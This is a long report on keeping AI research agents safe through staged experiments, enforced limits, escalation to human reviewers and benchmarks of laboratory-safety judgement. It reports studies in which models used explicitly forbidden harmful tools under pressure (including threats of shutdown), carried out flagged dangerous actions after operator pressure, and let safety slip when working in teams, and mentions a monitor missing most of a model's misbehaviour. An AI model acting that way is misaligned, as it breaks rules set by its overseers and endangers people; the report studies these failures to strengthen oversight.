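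The Royal Statistical Society recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to appear. One design it suggested doses volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, so that six pairs need only five intervals. Headaches alone might not have stopped the TGN1412 trial, but the men's blood pressure dropped about four hours after the infusion. With a day between pairs, the trial would have taken five days longer, and probably one man would have ended up in intensive care instead of six.

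The British expert group also recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports. European guidance now covers when to stop a study and when to move to the next dose, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*.

For a research agent, the interval has to cover the time an effect takes to appear plus the time needed to measure it and respond. Everything the agent starts within that interval belongs to the same stage. The Ginkgo protein project ran about 600 tests a day. If a harmful effect took a day to appear, the project's smallest possible stage at that pace would have been about 600 tests.

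### When staging fails

Using less material hardly helps if one self-replicating unit is enough to cause the catastrophe. A culture a million times smaller is only about 20 doublings behind, so bacteria that double every hour would catch up in less than a day. Starting with a few mirror bacteria would be little safer than starting with a flask of them. Weakening the organism can still help, but only if someone can test the weakness without making the dangerous version. Otherwise, the experiment should wait, as the Asilomar participants decided for their most dangerous cases.

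Staging also fails if the harm takes longer to appear than anyone will wait. Dar and colleagues considered a strangelet that might take up to a billion years to consume the Earth, so a cautious first year at RHIC would have revealed nothing about it. Before relying on stages, an agent should say how long the mechanism could take to produce a visible sign.

The danger that is hardest to notice in small trials is a threshold that only a larger one crosses. Suppose that each infection, reaction or copy of a program causes *k* more on average. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) events, counting the first, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of hosts, reactants or computers. When *k* rises with the size of the experiment, it can stay below 1 in every small trial and exceed 1 in the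 large one, which could then be a disaster even though all the small trials ended harmlessly.

The Morris worm had this problem. On a small test network where the worm checked each machine three times, its one-in-seven rule would have added less than half an extra copy per machine on average, compared with about ten possible on the internet. Measuring how the number of checks rose with the size of the network might have revealed the danger, but even many harmless small trials would not have.

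### Limits that the machines enforce

A stopping rule also has to bind the agent. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested broke explicit rules, so a written instruction to stop may not be enough. Several teams want the laboratory's own software to enforce the limits.

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, is a detailed proposal of this kind. It describes safe conditions as inequalities covering things like temperature, pressure, incompatible chemicals and the positions of robot arms. Before each operation, the software reserves the equipment, simulates every step from the present state to the intended one, and checks the simulation against the inequalities. The machines act only if the simulation passes, and they stop if the sensor readings differ too much from it.

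Another layer adjusts commands while the experiment is running. If the temperature limit is 80°C, the remaining margin is *h* = 80 − *T*, and the software requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* sets how cautious it is. With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by 3 degrees a minute at 50°C, by 1 degree a minute at 70°C, and not at all at 80°C. If the agent asks for more heat than this allows, the software substitutes the closest permitted command. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the equipment and on cooling strong enough to obey the command.

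In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an agent wants to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, so the software rejects the plan and the agent adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. However, the paper presents no new experiments and argues from existing systems and from tests in which language models missed laboratory hazards. In October, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Safe-SDL*, still described the design as a proposal that needed systematic safety tests on real hardware.

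*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that Google researchers tested on real robots, though only with food dyes and water. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before the robots run it. The simulation stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, together 72.0 mm across, into a trough 71.2 mm long. But it did not predict that dye would settle at the bottom of the wells, which made each dilution step carry forward nearly 70% of the dye instead of 50%. The procedure had broken no limit, so the agent detected the error only by comparing the measurements with a prediction. A person then found the cause on video.

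In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits can miss. They turned written laboratory rules into automatic checks and replayed 70 unsafe scenarios in simulation. The best automatic translation caught 41 of them, and a perfect translation caught 54. Every version missed the other 16 because the system had no type of check for hazards such as heat building up from a reaction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations of rules are often well formed but wrong in meaning, which can give false assurance.

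Even with better translation, somebody has to know which quantity matters and at what value it becomes dangerous before they can write a limit. A laboratory could grow a mirror bacterium without breaking any of the usual limits on temperature, pressure or volume. Simulation has the same weakness, because a simulation by the Castle Bravo designers would have left out the lithium-7 reaction too. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed limits restrict a laboratory to conditions that people have already studied.

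Limits are more useful for holding an agent to its current stage. A limit can cap the volume, the number of machines or the number of runs until somebody raises it, even if nobody knows exactly what might go wrong above it. The agent must not be able to change the limit. In *PUDA* (2026), agents cannot rewrite the code that controls the devices and instead choose from commands that people have reviewed. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a robot laboratory that saves its count of repeated failures, so that restarting the server does not reset the count.

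### Staging a program that copies itself

Take the training program that can start copies of itself on other computers. Suppose it should do so only when it needs more processing power, and the agent predicts *k* = 0.5 on a network of any size. The following plan is invented.

The administrators begin by weakening the program, much as the Asilomar participants weakened bacteria. Each copy shuts down unless a server that the agent cannot control renews its permission every minute. They test this by withholding permission from a version that cannot copy itself and checking that it stops.

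The program then runs on an isolated network of four computers, later on 16, and finally on 64. Each stage lasts longer than any delay the administrators can find in the code. A separate device logs every attempt to start a copy, including failed ones. On four computers the copies would soon run out of room, so counting only successful attempts would underestimate *k*.

At each stage the administrators observe 200 copies, restarting the program whenever it dies out. The prediction is about 100 attempts. They shut everything down and cancel the next stage if any of these things happens:

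- the 200 copies make more than 140 attempts
- the number of attempts rises by more than 40 from one stage to the next
- a copy tries to reach an address outside the network
- a copy is still running two minutes after losing permission
- the log has a gap

If the copies act independently and *k* is 0.5, random variation would push the count above 140 less than once in 10,000 stages. If *k* is 1, the count would stay at or below 140 less than once in 100,000. Neither figure allows for a fault in the log or for a *k* that rises only on networks of more than 64 computers. Passing the last stage might therefore justify a trial on 200 computers, if the people in charge approve it, but not a release onto the internet.

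Suppose the counts are 96, 109 and 158. The third breaks the rule, so the program stops, even if the agent has a convincing explanation for the extra attempts. To continue, the agent has to turn that explanation into a new prediction and test it on four computers again.

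## Stopping and handing the decision to people

A device can shut down a self-copying program when it makes too many attempts, but somebody still has to decide whether the test may start again. Escalation means stopping before a step and handing the decision to a person or committee with authority over it. Many steps that should be escalated won't break any limit, because nobody foresaw the danger well enough to set one, so an agent also needs a general rule for when to ask.

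### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose *p* is the chance that the next step causes a disaster, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the share of such disasters that reviewers would catch if the agent asked them first. *D* is the cost of asking, which is mostly delay but also includes the value of safe experiments that reviewers wrongly refuse. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, plus *D*. Asking is better when

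*p* × *L* × *c* > *D*

For ordinary mishaps, comparing the expected savings from asking with the cost of waiting gives sensible answers. If a step has a 1% chance of ruining a $20,000 instrument and reviewers would catch half of such mistakes, asking saves $100 on average, so the agent should carry on without asking if the wait costs $500.

Suppose the step might kill a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. If a delay costs $10,000 and reviewers catch half of disasters, the agent should ask them whenever *p* is above 2 in a billion. Even if they catch only one in 100, it should ask whenever *p* is above one in 10 million.

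No agent can support a figure that low with its own judgement, so an agent that used only this formula would have to ask about every action, however harmless. The rule needs a second condition, that somebody has named a mechanism for catastrophe and nobody has ruled it out with evidence. When both conditions hold, the agent should stop and ask. For a flagged experiment, the second reviewer has already written down the most plausible mechanism, so the agent doesn't need to think of one.

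If nobody can rule out a mechanism for catastrophe, asking is nearly always the better choice under the formula. The agent should therefore examine the mechanism rather than refine its estimate of *p*. The main exception is when people would die because of the delay. If waiting a day for approval of a vaccine experiment would cause ten expected deaths, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2 in 100,000. Even then, the agent should look for a reviewer who can answer within the hour before it considers going ahead alone.

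If reviewers approve everything, *c* is zero and asking them is pointless. This doesn't make it acceptable to go ahead, because the formula leaves out the option of not doing the experiment. An agent should not estimate *c* itself, since a low estimate would excuse it from asking. Where a rule already requires approval, as in the upper tiers of the NIH guidelines, the agent has to ask regardless of the formula's result.

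### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose agents in ten laboratories independently consider the same harmful experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each of 100 agents independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.4%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that an agent can wrongly go ahead even when all the agents are unbiased and want what is best for everyone. Whether the experiment runs depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is likely to be more optimistic when more agents are judging. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

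One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure assumes the agents' mistakes are independent. Ten copies that shared every mistake would run the experiment only 5% of the time, but then all ten would run it. The curse can also arise inside one laboratory, if someone keeps giving a proposal that one agent has declined to other agents until one accepts.

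Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their information and reasoning, they can discount their own judgement, or they can let the group decide. Discounting works even when they can't communicate. If any other agent has already released a dangerous organism, one more refusal changes nothing, so an agent's decision matters only if all the others have declined. Each agent should therefore ask what it would believe if it knew that they had. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates that the benefit is above zero, but each of four agents should act only if the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates. (Laboratory accidents are different, because each extra run is another chance of an accident and one more refusal always helps.)

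Bostrom and colleagues cite the pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference as an example of letting the group decide. The obvious objection is that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped.

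The objection is weaker for research agents, because an agent that escalates can still argue as hard as it likes that the experiment is safe. As in Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", it gives up only the power to act on that opinion alone.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If any of ten reviewers can veto an experiment, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, they will block about 40% of safe experiments. A single specific objection should therefore pause an experiment, but someone with authority should then decide whether the objection is right.

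### Checking whether others have declined

An agent that judges an experiment safe should find out whether others have already refused to run it. Suppose one flagged experiment in 100 is harmful, and that agents wrongly accept 5% of harmful experiments and wrongly decline 10% of safe ones. If an agent knows only that it judged an experiment safe, the chance that the experiment is harmful is about one in 1,800.

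Now the agent learns that three other agents have independently declined. All three would decline a harmful experiment about 86% of the time, but a safe one only 0.1% of the time, so the chance that this experiment is harmful rises to about one in three. If the three are copies of one model, their refusals are weaker evidence, but still some evidence, of harm.

This check needs a register of refusals, which could be part of the shared ledger for a risk budget. The register would need some protection, because a searchable list of experiments that agents consider catastrophic would help anyone trying to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about sharing information in general. The register could reveal only that somebody declined a similar experiment and how to contact the reviewers. Until most laboratories contribute to it, finding no refusals would be weak evidence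 that nobody had declined a similar experiment.

### What the agent hands over

A report has to give reviewers enough information to disagree with the agent. The table shows what such a report might contain for the self-copying training program, after its third count broke the stopping rule.

| Part of the report | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | On a large network, each copy could start more than one other copy, and the program would spread until it ran out of computers |
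| Raw evidence | 200 copies made 96 attempts on 4 computers, 109 on 16 and 158 on 64; the full log is attached |
| Interpretation | A timing fault probably made some copies repeat failed attempts |
| Weakest step | The claim that the fault explains the extra attempts; if it doesn't, each copy now makes about 0.8 attempts, and this could pass 1 on a larger network |
| Earlier refusals | None found, but only this laboratory's records were available |
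| Options | Abandon the program; remove its ability to copy itself; fix the fault and start again on 4 computers with a new prediction |
| If nobody answers | The program stays off |

The agent's interpretation has its own row so that reviewers can examine the evidence and write down their own view first. Anthropic's monitor missed nearly everything in the Mythos 5 run when it had access to the model's reasoning, and an agent's reasoning can persuade people too. An agent biased towards continuing could also list that option alongside two bad alternatives, so reviewers should be free to add others.

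The last row matters most at night and at weekends. The experiment should stay stopped until a person with authority says it can continue. An agent should not write that it will continue at 5 p.m. unless somebody objects, because silence from someone who hasn't read the message would then count as approval.

Some experiments are dangerous to leave half finished. If the stirrer in a reaction vessel stops, for example, the mixture may overheat. The agent should ask people before it begins a step that cannot be safely paused, and the plan should describe how to leave the experiment safely for several days at each stage. If something goes wrong while the agent waits for a decision, it may take emergency measures that people approved beforehand, such as cooling the vessel or closing a valve.

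While it waits for a decision, the agent can keep the experiment in a safe condition, analyse the data it already has, answer the reviewers' questions and do unrelated work that has already passed screening. It should not try the disputed step on a smaller scale, split it into pieces that need no approval, pass it to another agent or look for a more lenient reviewer.

### When each agent leaves it to another

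AutoDNA divides its work among six agents, so each agent can do its own job properly while none checks whether the whole experiment is safe. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, which is why a bystander in a crowd may be less likely to help than someone who is alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens to AI agents. In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

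In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was, on average, 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models.

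The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to find out that it was missing patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions focused on safety, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible. Requiring coding agents to escalate any safety concern to the manager did not reliably close the gap either, probably because an agent has nothing to report if it never runs the test that would raise a concern.

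Naming one agent as safety lead worked much better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Across all five models, teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. When the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone before the work began, the gain was 32 points. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

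The results were less pronounced in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will behave well on another. The lead and the document together still helped most, although they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

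All the agents were Claude models, and the manager that received their concerns was an AI, so the study provides little evidence about when an agent will turn to a person. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure directly whether research agents stop and ask for help at the right moment in a hazardous experiment. This gap is serious because every safeguard that relies on escalation assumes that agents will do so.

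*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often twelve models went along with a unanimous group of other agents that disagreed with them. They did so on 13.3% of questions when they gave only an answer, and on 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. Both rates are well below the paper's figure of 32% for people, but an agent that drops a correct warning even one time in 15 is a weak final safeguard. A team should have each agent record its concerns before seeing the others' opinions.

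A laboratory with several agents should appoint one as safety lead, give it the power to halt the whole experiment, and have it test the complete procedure instead of waiting for complaints. The safety lead should report to a named person, because if it is built on the same model as the other agents, it will share many of their blind spots.

### Who sits on a biosafety committee

In biology, the obvious recipient of an agent's report is the research institution's biosafety committee, which reviews work with modified organisms or dangerous biological material. NIH requires the committee to have at least five members who together can judge the risks of the work. Two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. Institutions that use high-containment laboratories, grow more than 10 litres of culture or work with gene drives must also have a biosafety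 officer on the committee. NIH recommends adding a member of the technical staff.

The committee independently assesses the containment the work needs, then reviews the facilities, procedures and training of the people involved. Members may not help decide on a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, though they can answer questions about it. NIH (2025) tells committees to conduct formal business only when enough members are present, and not to black out members' names in the minutes. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

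If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the committee cannot authorise it until NIH decides what containment it needs. This rule is especially relevant to agents that try new things. Sending the most unusual proposals to NIH is sensible, but it takes time.

Many laboratories have no such duty. The NIH guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, and NIH only encourages everyone else to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that no single federal law covers biosafety, and that only the programme for certain listed agents and toxins carries enforceable legal penalties. A privately funded company with a self-driving laboratory might have nobody to receive the report unless it set up its own committee. Computational experiments usually have no equivalent body.

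### How well committees perform

Nobody seems to have measured what share of dangerous proposals biosafety committees catch. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* collected 541 responses in a 2024 survey of biosafety professionals and committee contacts, but its questions about effectiveness asked for their opinions, and they are not the best judges of a system they help run.

The nearest evidence comes from committees that review animal experiments. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a study based on interviews with 28 members of these committees at four universities in western Canada. The study found a bias towards the interests of science and the institution, and concluded that heavy workloads may affect reviews. Biosafety committees have similar members and pressures, so they may well have the same problems, but 28 interviews about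 a different kind of committee can't establish that.

The invented proposals used to check whether reviewers are still paying attention could also measure *c*. If reviewers stopped 12 of 20, the best estimate would be 60%, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from 36 to 81%. Even a rough estimate would help show how much risk remains after review. If *c* is 60%, an experiment with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe still contributes a risk of 4 in 10,000 even with review.

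### How RHIC's approval outlived its safety argument

Reviewers can also approve an experiment for reasons that later turn out to be wrong. As Kent understands it, RHIC's authorisation rested partly on reassurances that Jaffe and colleagues later withdrew. Brookhaven and others had also used the first version of the Jaffe report to reassure the public that the risk was negligible.

In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that their bounds could fail under some further pessimistic assumptions, and stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent thinks this response was scientifically adequate and that the new position may be defensible. But the government and the public had heard a different argument for safety. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought new authorisation nor drew attention to the change. In April 2003 its website still directed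 readers to the original version.

The revised argument may have been good enough to win approval again, but nobody with authority appears to have been asked. To prevent this, reviewers can list the claims on which their approval depends, such as a particular bound or the result of a containment test. If one of those claims changes, the approval lapses until they review the change. The laboratory's software should enforce this, because a research agent can revise its safety argument many times a day and the reviewers may not know about the revisions.

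### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about an unusual experiment are often the people who want to do it. Physicists assessed the risk of RHIC partly because few others could follow the calculations. Kent wants outside experts to take part, and warns that safety reports can otherwise look like public relations for a decision managers have already made, and that this damages the public's trust in all scientists.

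NIH's conflict-of-interest rule keeps committee members from judging their own projects, but they can still judge those of colleagues whose grants help pay for the building they share. On a committee of five with two outsiders, insiders still have the majority.

Experts with a stake in the outcome can still take part if they are divided into blue and red teams, as Ord and colleagues suggest. The red team, which argues that the danger is real, should get credit for the flaws it finds, because its members may otherwise hold back criticism of people they will work with again. Someone on neither team should make the decision, since a team whose job is to find danger will nearly always find some.

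The person deciding also needs to know where the agents disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from several AIs at once, and found that a single dissenting AI made them less likely to conform and more willing to reconsider. It also warns that agreement among many copies of an AI could create an "artificial majority". If nine agents think an experiment is safe and one has found a specific flaw, a summary that reports only 90% confidence leaves out the flaw, which is the most useful information the agents have.

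People should not hand the whole decision back to AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The paper is about AI that develops other AI, but the advice applies equally well to an agent's report on a virus or a chemical reaction.

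### More proposals than people can read

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that generating ideas for experiments now costs almost nothing. They expect the bottleneck to move to the money, materials and equipment needed to test the ideas. Safety reviewers' time is also scarce, and it is harder to increase.

UMass Dartmouth already limits the number of items on each committee agenda to keep the workload reasonable. Suppose a committee meets monthly and can properly consider ten flagged experiments each time, or 120 a year. If two rounds of checks let through one false alarm for every 10,000 experiments, a laboratory working at the pace of the Ginkgo protein project would send the committee about 22 a year, and six such laboratories would send more than it could properly consider.

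The committee could then read faster, which would lower *c*, or let a queue build up, which would raise *D*. A queue is less harmful. Even if the wait is 90 days and each day costs $10,000, asking is worthwhile whenever a disaster that could kill a million people has a probability above about 2 in 10 million. A better solution is to limit how many flagged experiments each laboratory may submit, so that its agents have to choose the most valuable ones and drop the rest.

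According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who develops AI systems for laboratories, recommends adding a simpler rule to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The agent then only has to notice when it is about to do something that isn't in the protocol, which is much easier than recognising a danger.

It is hard to decide how detailed the protocol should be. If it lists every step, an agent that improves a recipe over many rounds will constantly have to ask permission to depart from it. At 600 tests a day, departures in 5% of tests would mean 30 requests, or five hours of work for a person who spends ten minutes on each. If the protocol only tells the agent to optimise the yield, almost anything counts as following it, and the agent will almost never have to ask. A workable protocol would set ranges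 for the materials, quantities and conditions, and let the agent choose freely within them. People would have to assess the full ranges beforehand, including the most dangerous combination they allow.

Cong also thinks an AI is unlikely to escape its constraints and cause physical harm, because it would need a human accomplice to make and release something like a virus. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate harm but much less so about accidents, because people can help with a dangerous experiment without bad intentions. For example, the person who refills AutoDNA's pipette tips is helping with whatever experiment it is running.

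Human approval can also become a formality. Clymer and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They observe that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" are still unclear. At a minimum, the reviewer should have seen the raw evidence, had time to read it and been free to refuse without harming their career. A laboratory can check the first two from its records. The third is harder to verify, but the laboratory should investigate if a reviewer has approved several hundred flagged experiments and never refused or changed one.

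## Testing whether an AI agent can make this judgement

A laboratory can mix invented dangerous proposals with real ones to check that its human reviewers are still paying attention. It could test a research agent the same way before relying on it to screen and assess experiments and to stop when it should. No published test seems to do this for catastrophes. Several published tests cover ordinary laboratory hazards such as spills and incompatible chemicals, and in these tests models usually did better at answering questions about safety than at working safely.

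### Recognising ordinary hazards

LabSafety Bench, which researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The best of the 19 models tested got 86.55% of the text questions right. But when the models had to identify the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70%. The models tended to stress some hazards and miss others, and a single missed hazard can cause an accident.

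A multiple-choice question has the right answer among its options, so a model only has to recognise it. A research agent has a harder task, because it has to identify the possible dangers itself. The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much more capable.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Their 164 tasks fall into four levels of risk. At the second-highest level the right response is to stop and alert someone, and at the highest it is to refuse. More than 30 models answered multiple-choice questions about the tasks, then semi-open questions that asked them to list what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do. Scores were on average 32.0% lower on the semi-open questions.

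GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both got 73.2% on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores on the semi-open questions were 41.7 and 51.2 respectively. A laboratory that looked only at the multiple-choice results would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a model loses marks for naming a sensible hazard that is not in the answer key. This can't explain all of it, because trained people's scores on the same test fell only from 92.0 to 87.3. A more worrying result is that GPT-5.2, which had the best safety score in the main results, underestimated the danger in 32.9% of cases at the two highest levels of risk, compared with 5.5% for people.

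Laboratory judgements are still hard for newer models, as they are for people. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 756 open questions based on real laboratory records, and the models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. On the questions about experimental safety, GPT-5.5 scored 46.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 36.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.2%. Five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9% on a subset of 100 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%.

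Experts examined the errors of the three best models and found that 40.0% involved misreading the evidence, while another 35.8% were explanations or recommendations that conflicted with the state of the experiment. Better cameras and instruments might reduce the misreadings, but they would not help an agent that reads the evidence correctly and then recommends the wrong action.

### Finishing the task unsafely

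A robot can complete a laboratory task and still do something dangerous on the way. *SafeLab*, a simulated test from 2026, has 64 tasks and two scores, one for finishing the task and one for finishing it without ever breaking a safety condition. Five robot-control programs scored more than 30 percentage points lower on finishing safely than on finishing in all three areas tested, which were handling liquids, operating instruments and moving glassware. When the researchers replayed 50 of the runs on real equipment, the safety results matched the simulation in 86% of them.

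A robot that succeeds more often is not necessarily safer. In one set of results in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which covers robots outside laboratories, the success rate rose from 43.1% for the weakest program to 81.9% for the strongest, while the safety score stayed between about 49% and 52%. Nearly half of the successful runs were unsafe for both weak and strong programs. A laboratory that picks its agent by how many experiments the agent completes could therefore end up with more unsafe experiments.

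These programs mostly failed at controlling a robot's movements, which is different from failing to judge whether a task should go ahead. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested that judgement in six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on six laboratory tasks and five household ones. Each instruction was harmless in itself, but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge. The records show that one item is a *Salmonella* culture, and the fridge is only for reagents.

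Alt gave each model the same information in six forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated robot arm. The only safe response was to decline and tell a person. If the model declined, the operator pressed it up to three times, first by reassuring it, then by claiming authority, and finally by pointing out the downsides of refusing.

On average, the models carried out the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

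In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in all but one of its unsafe episodes. For that model, at least, better training in spotting hazards would hardly help, because it already spots them and sometimes acts anyway.

*SayDo* comes closest to measuring whether an AI stops and tells a person at the right moment, but the models it tested were following somebody else's instructions, one small task at a time. A research agent has to judge an experiment that it chose itself and may have worked on for days, and agents judge less reliably once they have committed to a plan.

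### Breaking rules under pressure

An agent may also knowingly break a rule because it gets in the way. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. For each job, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The instructions explicitly forbade the harmful tool and described the harm it would do.

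The researchers had set the safe tool to always return an error. They told the agent that the error was not its fault, then sent it up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the version with time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the later messages came from more senior people. Other versions used financial losses, scarce resources, threats to shut down or replace the agent, offers of power, and assurances that nobody was watching.

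Before any pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end, they had used it in 46.9%, with rates ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so confusion about the rule does not explain their behaviour.

The increase probably overstates the effect of pressure, because an agent also had many more turns in which to give in, up to 156 by the end compared with at most 12 before the first message. But the extra turns can't explain why the models differed so much. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 looked equally safe without pressure, at 3.7% and 3.6%, but by the end Gemini had reached 77.8% and Claude only 12.2%.

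Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%, and the figure for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about the tool's consequences was the same. This is a bad sign for catastrophe assessment, since a dangerous experiment can easily have a dull name. The mousepox experiment, for example, would have been described as research on controlling mice.

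The models in this study are now old, and current ones may not do as badly. In *Study*, a University of Maryland news article about the work, Shabihi argues that developers must train models to accept failure. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5, whose final training left out exercises that rewarded accepting failure, suggests the same.

### What these tests leave out

All these tests use known hazards. Models' training data probably includes thousands of pages about acids, bleach and open flames. A mechanism that could cause a catastrophe may not appear in any safety manual, and finding it may require combining facts from different fields, as it did for mousepox.

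The tests also barely measure how well a model estimates probabilities. A robot about to pour bleach into acid should stop whether the chance of harm is 50% or 90%. But when an experiment could cause a catastrophe, the decision to go ahead can depend on whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. A model could get full marks on every test described so far without being able to tell those two risks apart.

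Finally, most of the tests reward an answer or a completed task. Few check whether the agent hands the decision to a person before the irreversible step.

### A test for catastrophic judgement

The following design combines the best features of these tests. Nobody has tried it.

The agent runs a long research project in a simulated laboratory or computer network. Most of its work is routine, but in some projects one step could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Each dangerous project has a harmless twin that differs in a single fact. For the training program that can start copies of itself, that fact might be whether the program can reach outside machines, which is shown in one line of the administrator's log. The agent would normally read the log, but nothing in its instructions draws attention to that line.

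Without the twins, an agent could pass by stopping whenever it saw a word like "virus" or "self-copying". *PropensityBench* suggests some models rely on such words. The biological cases should use invented organisms whose properties the test supplies, so a leaked copy of the test would not list dangerous experiments.

The agent gets three separate scores:

| Score | What the agent has to do | How to mark it |
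|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Describe the catastrophe mechanism before the dangerous step | Experts compare its notes with the mechanism the test's designers had in mind, and accept any other that is sound |
| Estimating | Give a risk bound, or say that it cannot support one | Compare its figure with the true probability, which the designers set when they built the simulation |
| Escalating | Stop before the step and hand the decision to a person | Check the record of what the machines did, whatever the agent wrote |

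A single combined score would not show why an agent failed. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous experiments, one agent notices the danger in 95 but escalates only 40, while another notices it in 40 and escalates all of them. Both let 60 through, but the first needs to learn to escalate the dangers it notices, while the second needs to learn to recognize more of them.

Estimates should lose marks for each factor of ten they are off by, because the Brier score hardly penalises errors in very small probabilities. In some cases, the records should contain too little evidence to support any small probability. The agent should then say so, and it should fail the case if it answers "one in a billion", even if the true probability is that low.

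### Counting needless alarms

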